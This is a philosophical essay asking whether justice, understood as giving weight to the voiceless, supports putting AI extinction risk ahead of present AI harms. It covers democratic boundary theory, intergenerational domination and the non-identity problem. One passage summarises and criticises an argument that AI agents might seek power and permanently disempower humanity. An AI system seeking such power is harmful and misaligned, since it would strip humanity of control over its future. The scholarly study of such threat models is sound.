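# Future generations as a constituency without a voice in setting AI priorities

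## What is the argument that justice favours future people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) poses several kinds of danger, and the people who work on them disagree about which should come first. Some prioritise present AI harms, those that AI systems already do. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives the example of a warehouse worker whose movements a surveillance algorithm dictates. Others prioritise extinction risk, the chance that humanity ends. Their usual example is a loss of control, in which developers build AI systems far more capable than people and cannot steer or stop them, and humanity loses its power over events and then dies out. Extinction is the extreme case of existential risk, which covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including lasting subjection to AI that people survive.

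Both concerns are under discussion today. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes how a model that assigns fewer resources to students with poor learning opportunities can lower their results, which then confirm the model's prediction. According to an opinion piece on Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese AI experts to the US Capitol in April 2026 to discuss the danger of uncontrolled AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) sorted 1,943 conclusions that they had extracted from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and found existential risk from AI to be the most polarised topic.

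Money, research talent and regulators' time are scarce, and critics argue that it is unjust to put preventing extinction first. They point out that AI already harms identifiable people, many of whom were badly off before it arrived, while extinction is a forecast. On this view, putting the forecast first means asking people who already bear more than their share to wait. The editors of *Nature* made a similar objection early and bluntly when, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, they urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) develop the objection more fully in *AI and the falling sky*. They argue that headlines about existential risk draw attention away from the fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits, above all for groups that history has already disadvantaged, and that a prophesied extinction can seem to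 justify sacrificing the rights of people alive now.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. Their concern is for the people who train AI and the victims of algorithmic discrimination. They argue that any violation of rights today looks small beside even a 1% chance of extinction multiplied by a practically endless line of future generations. They also note that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on keeping AI aligned with human goals. These critics object to ranking future people above people alive today, but none of them denies that future people matter. Müller and Spielkamp call that a valid moral claim, and Jecker and colleagues want existential risk taken seriously alongside other concerns.

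One reply accepts the critics' standard and turns it round. If justice means siding with people whom the powerful can safely ignore, then nobody fits the description better than people who are not yet born. Call this the disenfranchisement argument. In steps, it runs:

1. Justice gives special weight to those who have no say in a decision and stand to lose most from it.
2. Future people, meaning people not yet born who will or may exist, have no say in decisions about AI.
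3. Human extinction would cost them most.
4. AI carries a risk of extinction that people can reduce.
5. So anyone who wants justice to set AI priorities should put that risk first.

### Where the steps come from

The best-known wording of the claim that future people have no say comes from the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* is the standard popular defence of longtermism. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a newspaper essay from the same year, he defines this as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". (Müller and Spielkamp mostly attack a strong version, on which it is the most important priority of all.) He writes in the essay that future people cannot vote, lobby or run for office, so politicians have little reason to think about them. They also cannot write articles or march. He calls them "utterly disenfranchised"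 and "the true silent majority". In a passage of the book quoted by a review on The Conversation, he adds that people who do not exist yet cannot bargain or trade with anyone either.

The link with justice comes from the movements MacAskill associates with longtermism. According to the reviewer on The Conversation, he describes it as an extension of civil rights and women's suffrage, which increased the range of people a society considers when making decisions. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) quotes a passage from his book that presents Lay, an abolitionist whose contemporaries thought him eccentric, as a model for people now ridiculed for caring about those who will live thousands of years from now.

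On this basis, MacAskill makes a fairly modest request. Since no one can hand political power to the unborn, he writes, the living can at least give them "fair consideration" and act as trustees. He says that longtermism does not require sacrificing the present, and that people may care more about their contemporaries without ignoring their descendants. AI heads his list of neglected challenges, but the two AI dangers he describes in the essay are a permanent dictatorship and a loss of control to systems with alien aims, and people might survive either. He points out that future people have no vote, compares their cause to earlier movements and raises concerns about AI. He does not conclude from the missing vote that AI extinction risk should take priority over what AI does to people today.

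Other philosophers have made parts of the same argument. Sauchelli (2024), in *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks*, reports the view that future generations lack representation in present decisions and are "thus disadvantaged and powerless", which is close to how campaigners describe living minorities. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, examine justice, equality, freedom, legitimacy and democracy, which all seem at first to conflict with longtermism. They find the conflicts less obvious on closer inspection and suggest that some of these values might independently support longtermism.

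Practitioners come closest to applying the whole argument to AI. For *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss (2024) interviewed 53 lawyers and other advocates who work on existential risk, with AI as their leading concern. Bliss, a law professor, asked how the tradition of lawyers giving marginalised communities a legal voice changes when the client is a population that cannot speak at all. One interviewee called the movement to reduce existential risk perhaps the most inclusive there is, "a continuation of social justice" that sits above all other social movements. Another said future generations cannot "chime in" because there is no time travel.

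Although these advocates talk about voice, Bliss found that they choose causes by comparing problems' importance, neglect and tractability, and then look for the strategy with the greatest expected value. They put existential risk first because it is neglected and could affect a great many people. They consider future generations' lack of a voice later, when they ask how to represent those generations faithfully. In the interviews, they use the language of justice to describe what the work means to them rather than to explain why they rank causes as they do.

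More recent writing on AI also uses the language of justice between generations, but for concerns other than extinction. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) proposes a civil right of access to AI that spans generations, joined to a duty to preserve the environmental and infrastructural conditions that later generations will need. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* extends the scope of justice to future generations because of energy use and environmental burdens. Some of those who put extinction first in 2026 give a reason unrelated to justice. A January essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) calls reducing the risk "an overriding priority" because all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This argument rests on survival being a precondition for those efforts, so it would hold equally well if future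 people had a vote.

The closest the academic journals come to the argument that justice favours future people is when Jecker and colleagues ask whether one could reasonably call it unfair to prioritise existing people, or even say that it discriminates against future people. They then raise their own doubts about longtermism. The same issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics* includes *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity: the need for multigenerational bioethics* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024).

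No author seems to have published all five steps as one argument, so this version is a reconstruction. The claims that future people have no say (step 2) and that AI carries a reducible risk (step 4) are in print almost word for word. The claim that extinction would cost future people most (step 3) is in print too, though usually as a point about how many of them there are. Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* did much to establish the study of existential risk, writes that to neglect the risk "privileges a tiny minority of humans over the overwhelming majority yet to be born". Campaigners for the disadvantaged often take for granted that justice gives special weight to the voiceless (step 1), but extending this to the unborn as a rule of priority goes beyond MacAskill's "fair consideration". The conclusion (step 5) is also in print, but its derivation from justice is reconstructed.

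### How it differs from the argument from numbers

People often mistake the disenfranchisement argument for the better-known case for longtermism, which MacAskill sums up by saying that future people matter, there may be very many of them, and we can improve their lives. That case relies on multiplication. If N people will live later provided humanity survives, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by a small amount d saves d × N future lives on average. The reviewer on The Conversation puts N at 9.1 trillion if humanity lasts a million years with a population of only one billion. Cutting the risk by one in a million would then save about nine million lives on average, which few projects for people alive today can match.

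The disenfranchisement argument does not depend on there being many future people. If astronomers discovered that the Earth would become uninhabitable in a hundred years whatever anyone did, the number of people still to be born would fall to about ten billion, and the same cut in risk would be worth ten thousand lives instead of nine million. The argument from numbers would lose nearly all its force. But someone born in the 2090s would still have no vote on AI policy now, just like someone born in a million years, so the complaint about voice would stand.

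If future people could somehow vote in present elections, the argument from disenfranchisement would no longer apply, but multiplying by their numbers would give the same result. The comparison with women's suffrage also suggests that the argument from disenfranchisement doesn't depend on numbers, since the case for women's votes would have been no weaker had women been a tenth of the population.

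That independence makes the reply interesting to someone who finds the multiplication suspect, as Müller and Spielkamp do. They object to letting very large numbers outweigh rights, and a reply that rests on powerlessness does not obviously do that. It may still do so implicitly, because "most" in steps 1 and 3 could mean either that each future person loses more than each present person or that future people lose more in total, which depends on how many of them there are.

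### What each step would need

Justice gives special weight to those who have no say (step 1) only if the lack of a say is itself a reason for that weight, or a large part of one. But the disadvantaged may come first because others have wronged them, through discrimination or exploitation, and their silence in politics may be one of the results. If so, a group that no one has yet oppressed would not have the same claim just because it has no say. Step 1 also requires that those without a say get priority, which is more than fair consideration, since a trustee can consider a beneficiary fairly and still decide that someone else's need is more pressing.

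Future people clearly cannot vote, but step 2 also requires that their position resemble that of earlier excluded groups in the relevant respect. Before suffrage, women existed, asked for the vote and were refused, and nobody has refused the unborn in that way. The step also needs a comparison with living people, many of whom have next to no say over AI. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics guidance documents in which African and South American countries had no representation, and other research suggesting that the risk of discriminatory outcomes is particularly high outside the United States and Western Europe. If having no say is a matter of degree, a defender of step 2 has to show that future people have less say than these groups, and by enough to matter.

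Step 3 depends on whether extinction is a loss *to* future people. Those whom AI prevents from ever existing "are not wronged by never having existed", Jecker and colleagues write. If that is right, the argument does not cover the people it was meant to protect when AI causes extinction. Philosophers disagree about what makes extinction bad, and Torres (2025) sorts the main positions in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for instance because people die in terror. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because something of value is lost. But the disenfranchisement argument needs more than a further loss to the world, because it requires that the loss fall on someone with a claim to justice.

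Step 4 is the empirical step, and it requires both that the risk is real and that effort can reduce it. Bliss cites a survey of AI researchers whose median respondent put a 5% chance on "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, from AI that matches human abilities. The respondents were judging an event without precedent. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises a leading argument behind such judgements, formulated by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It holds that by 2070 developers will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so; that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy; that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over people; that the problem will grow until humanity as a whole is powerless; and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

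Thorstad questions how strongly AI agents would seek power. He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not necessarily rob a bank to get it, because he has other values that hold him back. The argument therefore has to show that AI agents would want power badly enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it, and he thinks the leading defences do not show this. Even if they did, people could live on under AI control, so the step as worded also needs a reason to think that disempowerment would lead to extinction.

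Much of the public disagreement seems to be about this step. Koçak and colleagues compared optimists and pessimists about existential risk and found that they differ mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who are at opposite ends of the debate, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, so an appeal to justice will not change either's mind. The appeal is meant for critics who might accept that there is some risk and still say that the living poor come first. A technology podcast is probably not the best place to find out how many such critics there are.

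The conclusion (step 5) needs a further premise to get from "special weight" to "first", because a group with special weight may still come second to a harm that is certain, close at hand, or easy to stop. The conclusion also matters only where work on extinction risk competes with work on present harms. MacAskill sees a "remarkable overlap" between what is best for people now and what is best for posterity, and counts controlling AI among his examples. Müller and Spielkamp accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other. But they argue that this cooperation fails as soon as one side treats existential risk as categorically more important than present harms, which is what step 5 requires.

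## Are future people disenfranchised, and more so than anyone else?

Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971, and the only obstacle was a law that men had written and could have changed. People who will be born in 2150 cannot vote on AI policy this year either, but no reform of the voting rules would help them, because they do not exist yet. MacAskill's phrase "utterly disenfranchised" suggests that the two groups are in the same position.

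The woman in Zurich suffered an injustice because other people could have let her vote and chose not to. It is harder to see who has wronged the person born in 2150. Arrhenius writes in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that future generations cannot take part in today's decisions because they are "simply not around". Blaming the living for that makes no more sense than complaining that nobody alive today had a vote in 1789. If step 2 of the disenfranchisement argument means only that future people do not vote, it follows from when they live and does not show that anyone has wronged them.

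The best reply is that living people wrong future people by ignoring interests that somebody could have represented. A newborn baby cannot vote or instruct a lawyer, and nobody thinks this is unjust. But a court that divided a dead parent's estate without considering the baby's share would wrong the baby, because a guardian could have spoken for it. Arrhenius leaves room for this view, since he counts future generations among those who could have proxies to speak for them.

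Tännsjö objects in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that political representatives have to answer to the people they represent, and future people cannot hold anyone responsible. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren compare representing future people to the work of lawyers and trustees, who often act for the dead or for heirs not yet born, but Tännsjö finds this unconvincing as a model for democracy. Beckman (2025) argues in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, however, that a claim to represent people can sometimes be democratically legitimate even if they never authorised it. It would still have to be settled which office could make such a claim for the unborn.

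The reply preserves step 2, but a defender must now show that governments ignore future people's interests, not just that future people cast no votes. The evidence for this is mixed. According to *Democracy and Future Generations* (2025), on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), democracies have a built-in bias toward the short term, yet they provide better for future generations than autocracies do in forest preservation, fiscal sustainability and early childhood education. Barrett and Schmidt know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. These comparisons don't show that any kind of government does enough, and wealth rather than democracy may explain the results on forests and early education. Those results are also weak evidence of how governments treat a small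 chance of catastrophe. Overall, the evidence suggests that democracies give future people's interests some weight, but probably too little.

### Who belongs in the constituency

A defender of step 2 might say that this is too weak, and that future people have a right to a say as well as to consideration. Whether they do depends on who belongs to "the people" a democracy should answer to, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan pointed out that a vote cannot settle this, because someone would first have to decide who may vote, and the same question would arise for that decision and every one before it. Arrhenius replies that no vote is needed, because who belongs should be worked out by argument, like the rest of democratic theory.

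In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini identifies two leading answers to that question. The all-affected principle holds, in Robert Goodin's words, that "all affected interests should have a say" in a decision. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone bound by the decision should have a say.

Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle with a hypothetical example about nuclear tests. The US government can explode a bomb over Nevada, where the fallout will harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind will carry the fallout into Mexico. It holds a referendum, and Americans vote for the border. If a democracy owes a say only to those who live inside it, excluding Mexicans from this vote was not wrong.

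Arrhenius's version of the principle gives people influence in proportion to what they have at stake, but that influence need not be a vote. It can be a veto, or only a right to join the discussion. This lets him answer a well-known counterexample from Robert Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but nobody thinks all five should vote on it. Arrhenius agrees, and would give the woman a veto and the men a chance to plead their case.

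Suppose a national parliament is deciding whether to make companies pass an outside safety test before they train AI models above a certain size. The rule would delay new products and slightly lower the chance that developers lose control of a model. Under the all-affected principle, the constituency for this decision includes people in other countries. If a loss of control killed everyone, a farmer in Chad would lose as much as a voter in the parliament's own country.

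Extending this to future people is harder. Tännsjö suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference, for that person, between the possible outcomes. A twenty-year-old who would otherwise live another sixty years has sixty years at stake in extinction. If a rule lowers the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, her stake in the rule is 0.06 years, or about three weeks of expected life. Arrhenius allows that influence may shrink with probability in this way. It is not clear how to measure the stake of someone born in 2150, because if humanity dies out before then, that person will never exist to be worse off.

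Tännsjö concludes that the all-affected principle does not cover people born beyond the next few generations. He argues that political decisions also settle who those people will be (the non-identity problem), so those who do come to exist could not have fared better under a different decision, and if nobody comes to exist, nobody can protest. He still believes it would be wrong to dispose of nuclear waste in a way that lowers the quality of later lives, though the wrong is not done to anyone in particular. He thinks citizens should treat this as a moral question and try to find the right answer together, without pretending that absent people are taking part. If he is right, the principle clearly covers only those future people who will exist whatever parliament decides, such as babies due next month, and they have living parents to look after them.

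Even if we reject Tännsjö's argument, weighting people's influence by the probability that their interests are at stake leaves each possible future person with very little. Any particular person who might be born in 2150 will exist only if a long series of couples meet and conceive at particular moments, so the chance that this person's interests are at stake is minute. A defender of future people's claim to influence can appeal instead to "whoever is alive in 2150". That phrase describes a weighty interest, but it doesn't pick out an individual whom anyone has shut out.

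### Whether we rule people who come later

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone a decision binds, whether or not it helps or hurts them. The parliament's safety rule binds companies and officials in its own country, so the farmer in Chad seems to have no claim to a say. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, rejected the principle as too narrow for a similar reason. Swedish rules for a nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen did not bind the Danes, who would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. He later came to think the principle's scope unclear. Anyone who broke South Africa's laws while there would be liable to prosecution, so on a natural reading South African law already binds everyone on Earth.

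A safety rule still in force in 2150 will bind the people alive then, so they too seem to qualify. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman disagrees. As Barrett and Schmidt report his argument, present governments cannot rule future people, because future people can repeal or modify the laws we pass now. The parliament of 2150 could repeal the safety rule, so the rule will still be in force only if people at the time have left it in place.

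Tyler John, whose reply Barrett and Schmidt also report, argues that whichever relation between ruler and ruled creates the need for legitimacy, whether coercion, domination or subordination, also exists between generations. History gives him some support, since the US Constitution still constrains American decisions and many former colonies still struggle to get rid of institutions that their colonisers installed. But laws that are hard to repeal can still be repealed, and Beckman's objection seems right for ordinary legislation.

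Beckman's reason, that later people can undo what earlier people did, does not apply to extinction. If parliament rejects the safety test, and developers then lose control and everyone dies, nobody in 2150 can reverse the decision. His conclusion still holds, because a government cannot rule people who never exist. The all-subjected principle therefore gives future people no say over AI on the ground that AI might wipe humanity out.

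Lock-in occurs when values, rulers or institutions become fixed for so long that later people cannot change them. AI might make this possible in at least two ways. Barrett and Schmidt mention dictators who use AI surveillance and life extension to stay in power for a very long time, and an AI system so powerful that the goals its makers first give it remain in force. In both cases, people living in 2150 would be unable to repeal arrangements that the present generation set up or allowed.

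Beckman has since adopted a stricter test. In the 2025 paper he argues that imposing burdens on people is neither necessary nor sufficient for governing them, and that the relevant condition is de facto authority, which he thinks is unlikely ever to hold between generations. He may well be right about a dictator who lives for centuries, since the people of 2150 would be ruled by a living contemporary. An AI system that enforced instructions written in the 2030s would come much closer to rule by the dead. How likely that is depends partly on how AI develops, which a political theorist is probably no better at predicting than anyone else.

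Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, also denies that legitimacy requires including future generations in democratic decisions. He distinguishes taking part in decisions about policy and law from determining the rules of the political framework. This distinction helps show what is special about lock-in, because people can accept that the unborn need no say in this year's laws and still object to a decision that denies them any say over the framework once they are alive.

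The same reasoning limits what present people may do in the name of future people. Institutional longtermism gives significant weight to the very long-term effects of institutions. Gregory and Maheshwari argue, against Barrett and Schmidt, that it is incompatible with democracy. They think it requires expert panels with vetoes over elected officials and protections that only a 90% supermajority could reverse. Longtermists need not want anything so rigid, and Barrett and Schmidt themselves warn against locking in values that may later turn out to be misguided. But a safety regime that nobody could repeal would create the relation that Beckman says is missing, because the future people it protected would also be subject to it.

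### Domination between generations

Another argument for giving future people a say appeals to freedom. In political philosophy, republicans hold that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. A slave is therefore unfree even under a kind master. Some republicans apply this to relations between generations, because earlier generations can shape the lives of later ones as they please, and later ones cannot check them. Barrett and Schmidt cite several works on this view, including an unpublished 2021 paper by Schmidt and Andreas Bengtson.

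Ojanen's *Technological Progress and Intergenerational Domination* applies this view to AI. He writes that current AI systems extrapolate existing social patterns into predictions, and that they may lock in discriminatory outcomes as they become part of the digital infrastructure. He thinks that present people dominate later ones whether or not harm results, and that only institutional representation of future generations in political decisions can make the relation less arbitrary. He also wants governments to preserve options and avoid technological lock-in.

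Critics reply that domination requires somebody who could deliberately interfere, while much of what one generation does to the next is a side effect. *Power and future people's freedom* (Beckman 2016) makes the related argument that greenhouse gas emissions do not amount to domination, because climate change can hurt people without putting them under anyone's power. Critics also reply that the idea proves too much. Every generation builds roads, writes constitutions and raises children without asking its successors, so everyone who has ever lived would have suffered domination. Ojanen answers that domination lies in the structure of the relation, and so needs neither a bad intention nor a bad result. This answers the first objection better than the second. If all generations are dominated by their predecessors, then so are today's data workers, who are also under the power of living employers.

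The domination view also fits badly with the conclusion of the disenfranchisement argument, because preventing extinction ensures that there will be future people for us to have power over and does not reduce that power. If the complaint is domination, the remedy is to limit what the living can impose. Ojanen's own example of something imposed is discrimination by AI systems already in use, which critics of longtermism want governments to deal with now.

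### More voiceless than whom?

Even if future people lack a voice in some sense that matters, step 2 also requires that they lack it more than others do. That depends on the measure, and there are at least four: whether people have a formal vote, whether they can speak, whether they can bargain or resist, and whether anyone else has a motive to defend them. The table compares future people with five other groups, each in relation to a decision about AI that some government is making now.

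| Group | Formal vote | Chance to speak | Power to bargain or resist | Others with a motive to defend them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | None | None | None now; may undo some decisions later | Strong if the danger is near, weak if it is remote |
| Children | None until they come of age | Yes, though adults may not listen | Little | Strong: parents, most of whom can vote |
| Resident non-citizens | Usually none in national elections | Yes, sometimes at the risk of removal | Some, through work and the courts | Relatives, employers, sometimes their home governments |
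| Data workers in poorer countries | At home, but not where the AI companies are based | Yes, but lawmakers abroad seldom hear | Weak, since companies can move the work | Campaigners and unions; their own governments may fear losing the jobs |
| People barred from voting, such as prisoners | Taken away or withheld | Yes, with limits | Little, mostly through the courts | Families and campaigners; politicians gain few votes by it |
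| The dead | None now, though many once had one | Only through what they left behind | None now, though wills and constitutions still bind | Heirs and admirers |

Future people cannot vote, but neither can several other groups. Children have no vote either, and the all-subjected principle gives them a stronger claim to one because the law already binds them. *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?* (Sjöstedt, 2023) treats the inclusion of young people and future generations together, but a ten-year-old today will live under this year's AI rules for about eight years before she can vote to change them. Disenfranchised prisoners are arguably worse off than either group, since somebody decided that their votes should not count. If disenfranchisement is unjust partly because it is an insult, future people have not suffered that part of the injustice.

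The strongest ground for step 2 is that future people have no chance to speak. A child can join a protest, a data worker can talk to a reporter, and the dead have left books. Arrhenius notes that the Danes, who had no vote on the Swedish nuclear plant, could still lobby the Swedes. Danes not yet born could not. Only animals seem to be in a comparable position, and Barrett and Schmidt describe them and future people together as "utterly disenfranchised". But many animals are suffering now, so an argument that favours those least able to speak might put them ahead of future people.

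Future people are also the least able to bargain over or resist present decisions. They cannot strike, sue or emigrate. Data workers are better placed in principle, though perhaps not by much in practice if the company can move its contract to another country the following month. Unlike anyone else in the table, however, future people can, after we are dead, reverse what we have done, unless we have locked it in.

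The order changes if groups are compared by who has a reason to defend them. If AI might cause extinction within a few decades, everyone now alive has a selfish reason to prevent it, and Barrett and Schmidt suggest that this could justify action against extinction risk even to people who do not care about the distant future. According to the book chapter *Three Challenges for Long-Term Decision-Making in Democracies* (2025), people's later selves are also among those who cannot take part in today's decisions. Most people want their later selves to be alive, so they have a reason to defend them. There is also some goodwill toward future people. Barrett and Schmidt cite a survey by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most lawyers and laypeople thought that the law should protect future people much more than it does, though saying so in a survey requires no sacrifice.

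Data workers have no such protection. The companies that hire them and the customers who use their work both gain from low pay, and nobody in a rich country risks death if conditions stay bad. If the reason to favour the voiceless is that nobody else will look after their interests, data workers have a better claim than the future people whom near-term extinction would prevent from being born. Future people have the better claim when the danger would come long after everyone now alive has died, as with an AI policy that slowly gives away human control over two centuries or a lock-in that suits the people who set it up.

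Combining the four measures into one score would require choosing weights, and the weights would decide the result. A defender of step 2 who stresses speech and bargaining will rank future people as the most disenfranchised, while a critic who stresses insult or the lack of defenders will not.

Future people's greater numbers do not make them more disenfranchised than other voiceless groups. Barrett and Schmidt report an estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people if humanity stays on Earth, about 10,000 for everyone alive today. But as with women's suffrage, the size of the group affects how much power it would have if it got the vote, not how voiceless each member is. With one vote per person, the living would cast about one vote in 10,000, and the data workers, a small minority of the living, would have practically no say. A defender can answer that more voiceless people make the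 total injustice greater, but that argument again relies on numbers.

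## Can people who do not yet exist be wronged by extinction or by a bad future?

If an AI system killed everyone in 2060, nobody would be born in 2150. Step 3 of the disenfranchisement argument is that future people would lose the most from extinction, which makes the people of 2150 victims. But they would never exist to lose anything. Barrett and Schmidt ask, "To whom have we acted unjustly if none come to exist?"

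The question matters because justice involves duties owed to someone, which philosophers call directed duties. If you promise to drive your neighbour to hospital and don't turn up, you have wronged her in particular. She can complain or ask for an apology, and she could have released you from the promise beforehand. If you are rich and never give to charity, you may be acting badly, but no particular poor person can say that you owed her the money. Any duty you have to give is undirected.

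Barrett and Schmidt follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating justice as part of what people owe to each other. At least some beneficence, meaning doing good for others whether or not they have a claim to it, falls outside what people owe to each other. A directed duty may also fall on a particular person. If you dent someone's car, justice may require that you pay for the repair, not just that somebody does.

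Longtermists usually appeal to beneficence, arguing that we should prevent extinction because so much good would be lost. That argument doesn't require anyone to have a complaint. The disenfranchisement argument is supposed to be stronger because it is modeled on movements whose members could say "you have wronged us". Its defenders therefore have to identify someone whom extinction would wrong.

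### Owing something to whoever turns out to exist

Even people who will certainly exist have trouble making a complaint against us. Suppose a doctor puts a woman on a medicine for three months and warns her that a baby conceived during that time will have chronic pain. If she waits, her baby will be healthy. She doesn't wait, and has a daughter who is often in pain but whose life is well worth living. The daughter cannot complain that she would have been better off if her mother had waited, because the healthy baby would have been a different child.

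This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Parfit assumes that who you are depends at least partly on the DNA you got from one particular egg and sperm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains. Kahane, in *Climate Change and Non Identity*, describes our existence as precarious because even a tiny change in the events leading to conception would have produced someone else.

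Public policy does the same thing on a much larger scale, by changing who meets whom and when they have children. A law that let companies automate most office work within five years would change where millions of people lived and whom they married. After a few generations, probably nobody alive would also have been born under a more cautious law. Suppose the automation leads to a dictatorship that uses AI to watch everyone, and a woman born under it in 2150 complains that the lawmakers of the 2020s harmed her. They could answer that she would not have existed without their law, and that her life is still worth living.

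Few people would accept this answer, and one way to reject it is to argue that the lawmakers can wrong her without making her worse off. Someone who sneaks into your house for a nap while you are at work, and leaves no trace, wrongs you in this way. Barrett and Schmidt report that many political philosophers think we owe it to future people not to bring them into existence below some minimum standard, or in conditions where others will violate their rights.

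Someone can also owe a duty to whoever fits a description, rather than to a named individual. Barrett and Schmidt cite Hare's *Voices from another world* (2007) and Kumar's *Risking Future Generations* (2018) for the idea of duties to "types" of people, or to people *de dicto* (roughly, "under a description"). The woman with the medicine owes something to "my child", whichever child that turns out to be. Likewise, the lawmakers owed a free country to whoever would be living there in 2150, so the woman born under the dictatorship can say that they owed it to her as one of those people.

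Katz describes how this works in contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. When we justify a principle about how to treat students, we justify it to students in general, so it doesn't matter which ones later enrol. But a teacher who breaks the principle wrongs the particular students in her class. Kumar applies contractualism to policies that risk seriously damaging later lives, and argues that such a policy often wrongs the people who will live in the further future. That seems a good answer to the lawmakers.

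It doesn't help with extinction, though. If the woman with the medicine decides never to have children, she has not broken her duty to "my child", because nobody fits that description. Likewise, if AI kills everyone in 2060, nobody will fit the description "whoever is alive in 2150". Barrett and Schmidt say only that we might have these duties *conditional on* there being future people.

Saying that the wrong lies in taking the risk does not help either. Suppose a company trains a model that has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and it kills no one. The people of 2150 say that the company gambled with their existence. But if the model had killed everyone, they would never have existed, so they were never in danger of being worse off. The company's contemporaries can complain much more easily, because each of them faced a 5% chance of being killed.

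However, some future people would die in an extinction, so they are not missing claimants. Roughly 130 million people are born each year. If AI killed everyone in 2050, close to three billion of the dead would be people not yet born today, none of them older than 24. They would have had no say in the decisions of the 2020s, and they would lose more years of life than almost anyone else. Step 3 is true of them, but they have the same complaint as a six-year-old alive now: somebody let them be killed. The sooner extinction comes, the fewer of them there would be. The trillions who might have lived after 2050 are in a different position, because they would never exist.

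### People who never exist

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a contractualist, argues that we cannot wrong people by failing to create them. If a principle permits us not to create some Person X, X could object to it only by bearing a burden because of it. But if we follow the principle, X never exists. Only people who do or will exist can reject a principle, so X has no complaint. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) quote this reasoning in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* and try to answer it.

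Scanlon's own theory supports the same conclusion. According to Beard and Kaczmarek, he restricts the grounds for rejecting a principle in two ways. Impersonal values don't count, so nobody can reject a principle just because a world with more happy people would be better. Only the reasons of individuals count, so nobody can reject a principle by adding up what a trillion unborn people would lose.

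Finneron-Burns still thinks human extinction would be wrong, for instance because it would cut short the lives of people who already exist. That reason applies to nearly every AI disaster people worry about. But if everyone alive freely decided not to have children, and the last people died comfortably in old age, we would have little to object to on her view.

Beard and Kaczmarek look for a way to include people who never exist. Some philosophers have suggested that not existing has the same value for a person as a life that is neither good nor bad. If so, anyone we fail to create loses the whole value of a good life. Beard and Kaczmarek point out that a contractualist could hardly accept this, since almost everything we do stops somebody from being conceived. If you take a later train, you may meet a different person and have different children. So many people would have strong objections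 that they could reject almost any principle.

Beard and Kaczmarek's own answer draws on Parfit's last paper. Parfit thought that coming into existence can be good for a person without being *better* for them than not existing, since if they had never existed, there would be no one for whom things were worse. So if we do not create someone who would have been happy, we have not burdened them, but we have failed to do something that would have been good for them. Beard and Kaczmarek ask why that should not also be a ground for complaint, since people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens.

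Finneron-Burns also objects that existence is not an interest, because you need to exist before you can have interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply with the case of a person whose life would be worse than nothing. Most of us think we would wrong this person by creating them, so a life can be bad for someone even though the alternative was never to exist. If so, it is hard to see why a life cannot be good for someone in the same sense.

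The reply is clever, but the two cases are not quite alike. If we create the miserable person, there is someone who can complain, but if we don't create the happy person, the only one with a complaint is somebody who would have existed had we acted differently. Beard and Kaczmarek accept this, and say that the interests we ignored are those of the person in the other outcome, who is glad to be alive. Contractualists can take that view, but Beard and Kaczmarek admit that their arguments could not force a contractualist to accept it, and that it is legitimate to say that potential people have no claims against us.

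They also suggest that a claim to be created may be weaker than a claim to be better off, so that even a huge benefit to a merely possible person need not outweigh a smaller one to somebody who exists. A contractualist who accepts claims to exist probably has to say something like this to explain why couples may choose not to have children. But it weakens the disenfranchisement argument. If a couple's wish for a quiet life can outweigh a claim to exist, a data worker's claim not to be traumatised by her job probably can too. A claim to exist might still count for something against a company's wish to release a product six months early.

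Hare offers a different reason to give weight to people who never exist. He attacks moral actualism, on which only an act's effects on actual people, those who do or will exist, make it right or wrong. He argues that on this view, whether an act is wrong can depend on whether someone performs it. Suppose a couple could conceive a child who would spend its whole short life in agony. If they decide not to, the child never becomes actual, so for an actualist its agony was no reason against conceiving it. If they go ahead, the child is actual and they have done something terrible. The couple cannot tell whether the act is wrong until they know whether they will do it, so actualism cannot help them decide. Hare rejects the claim that non-existence is morally neutral.

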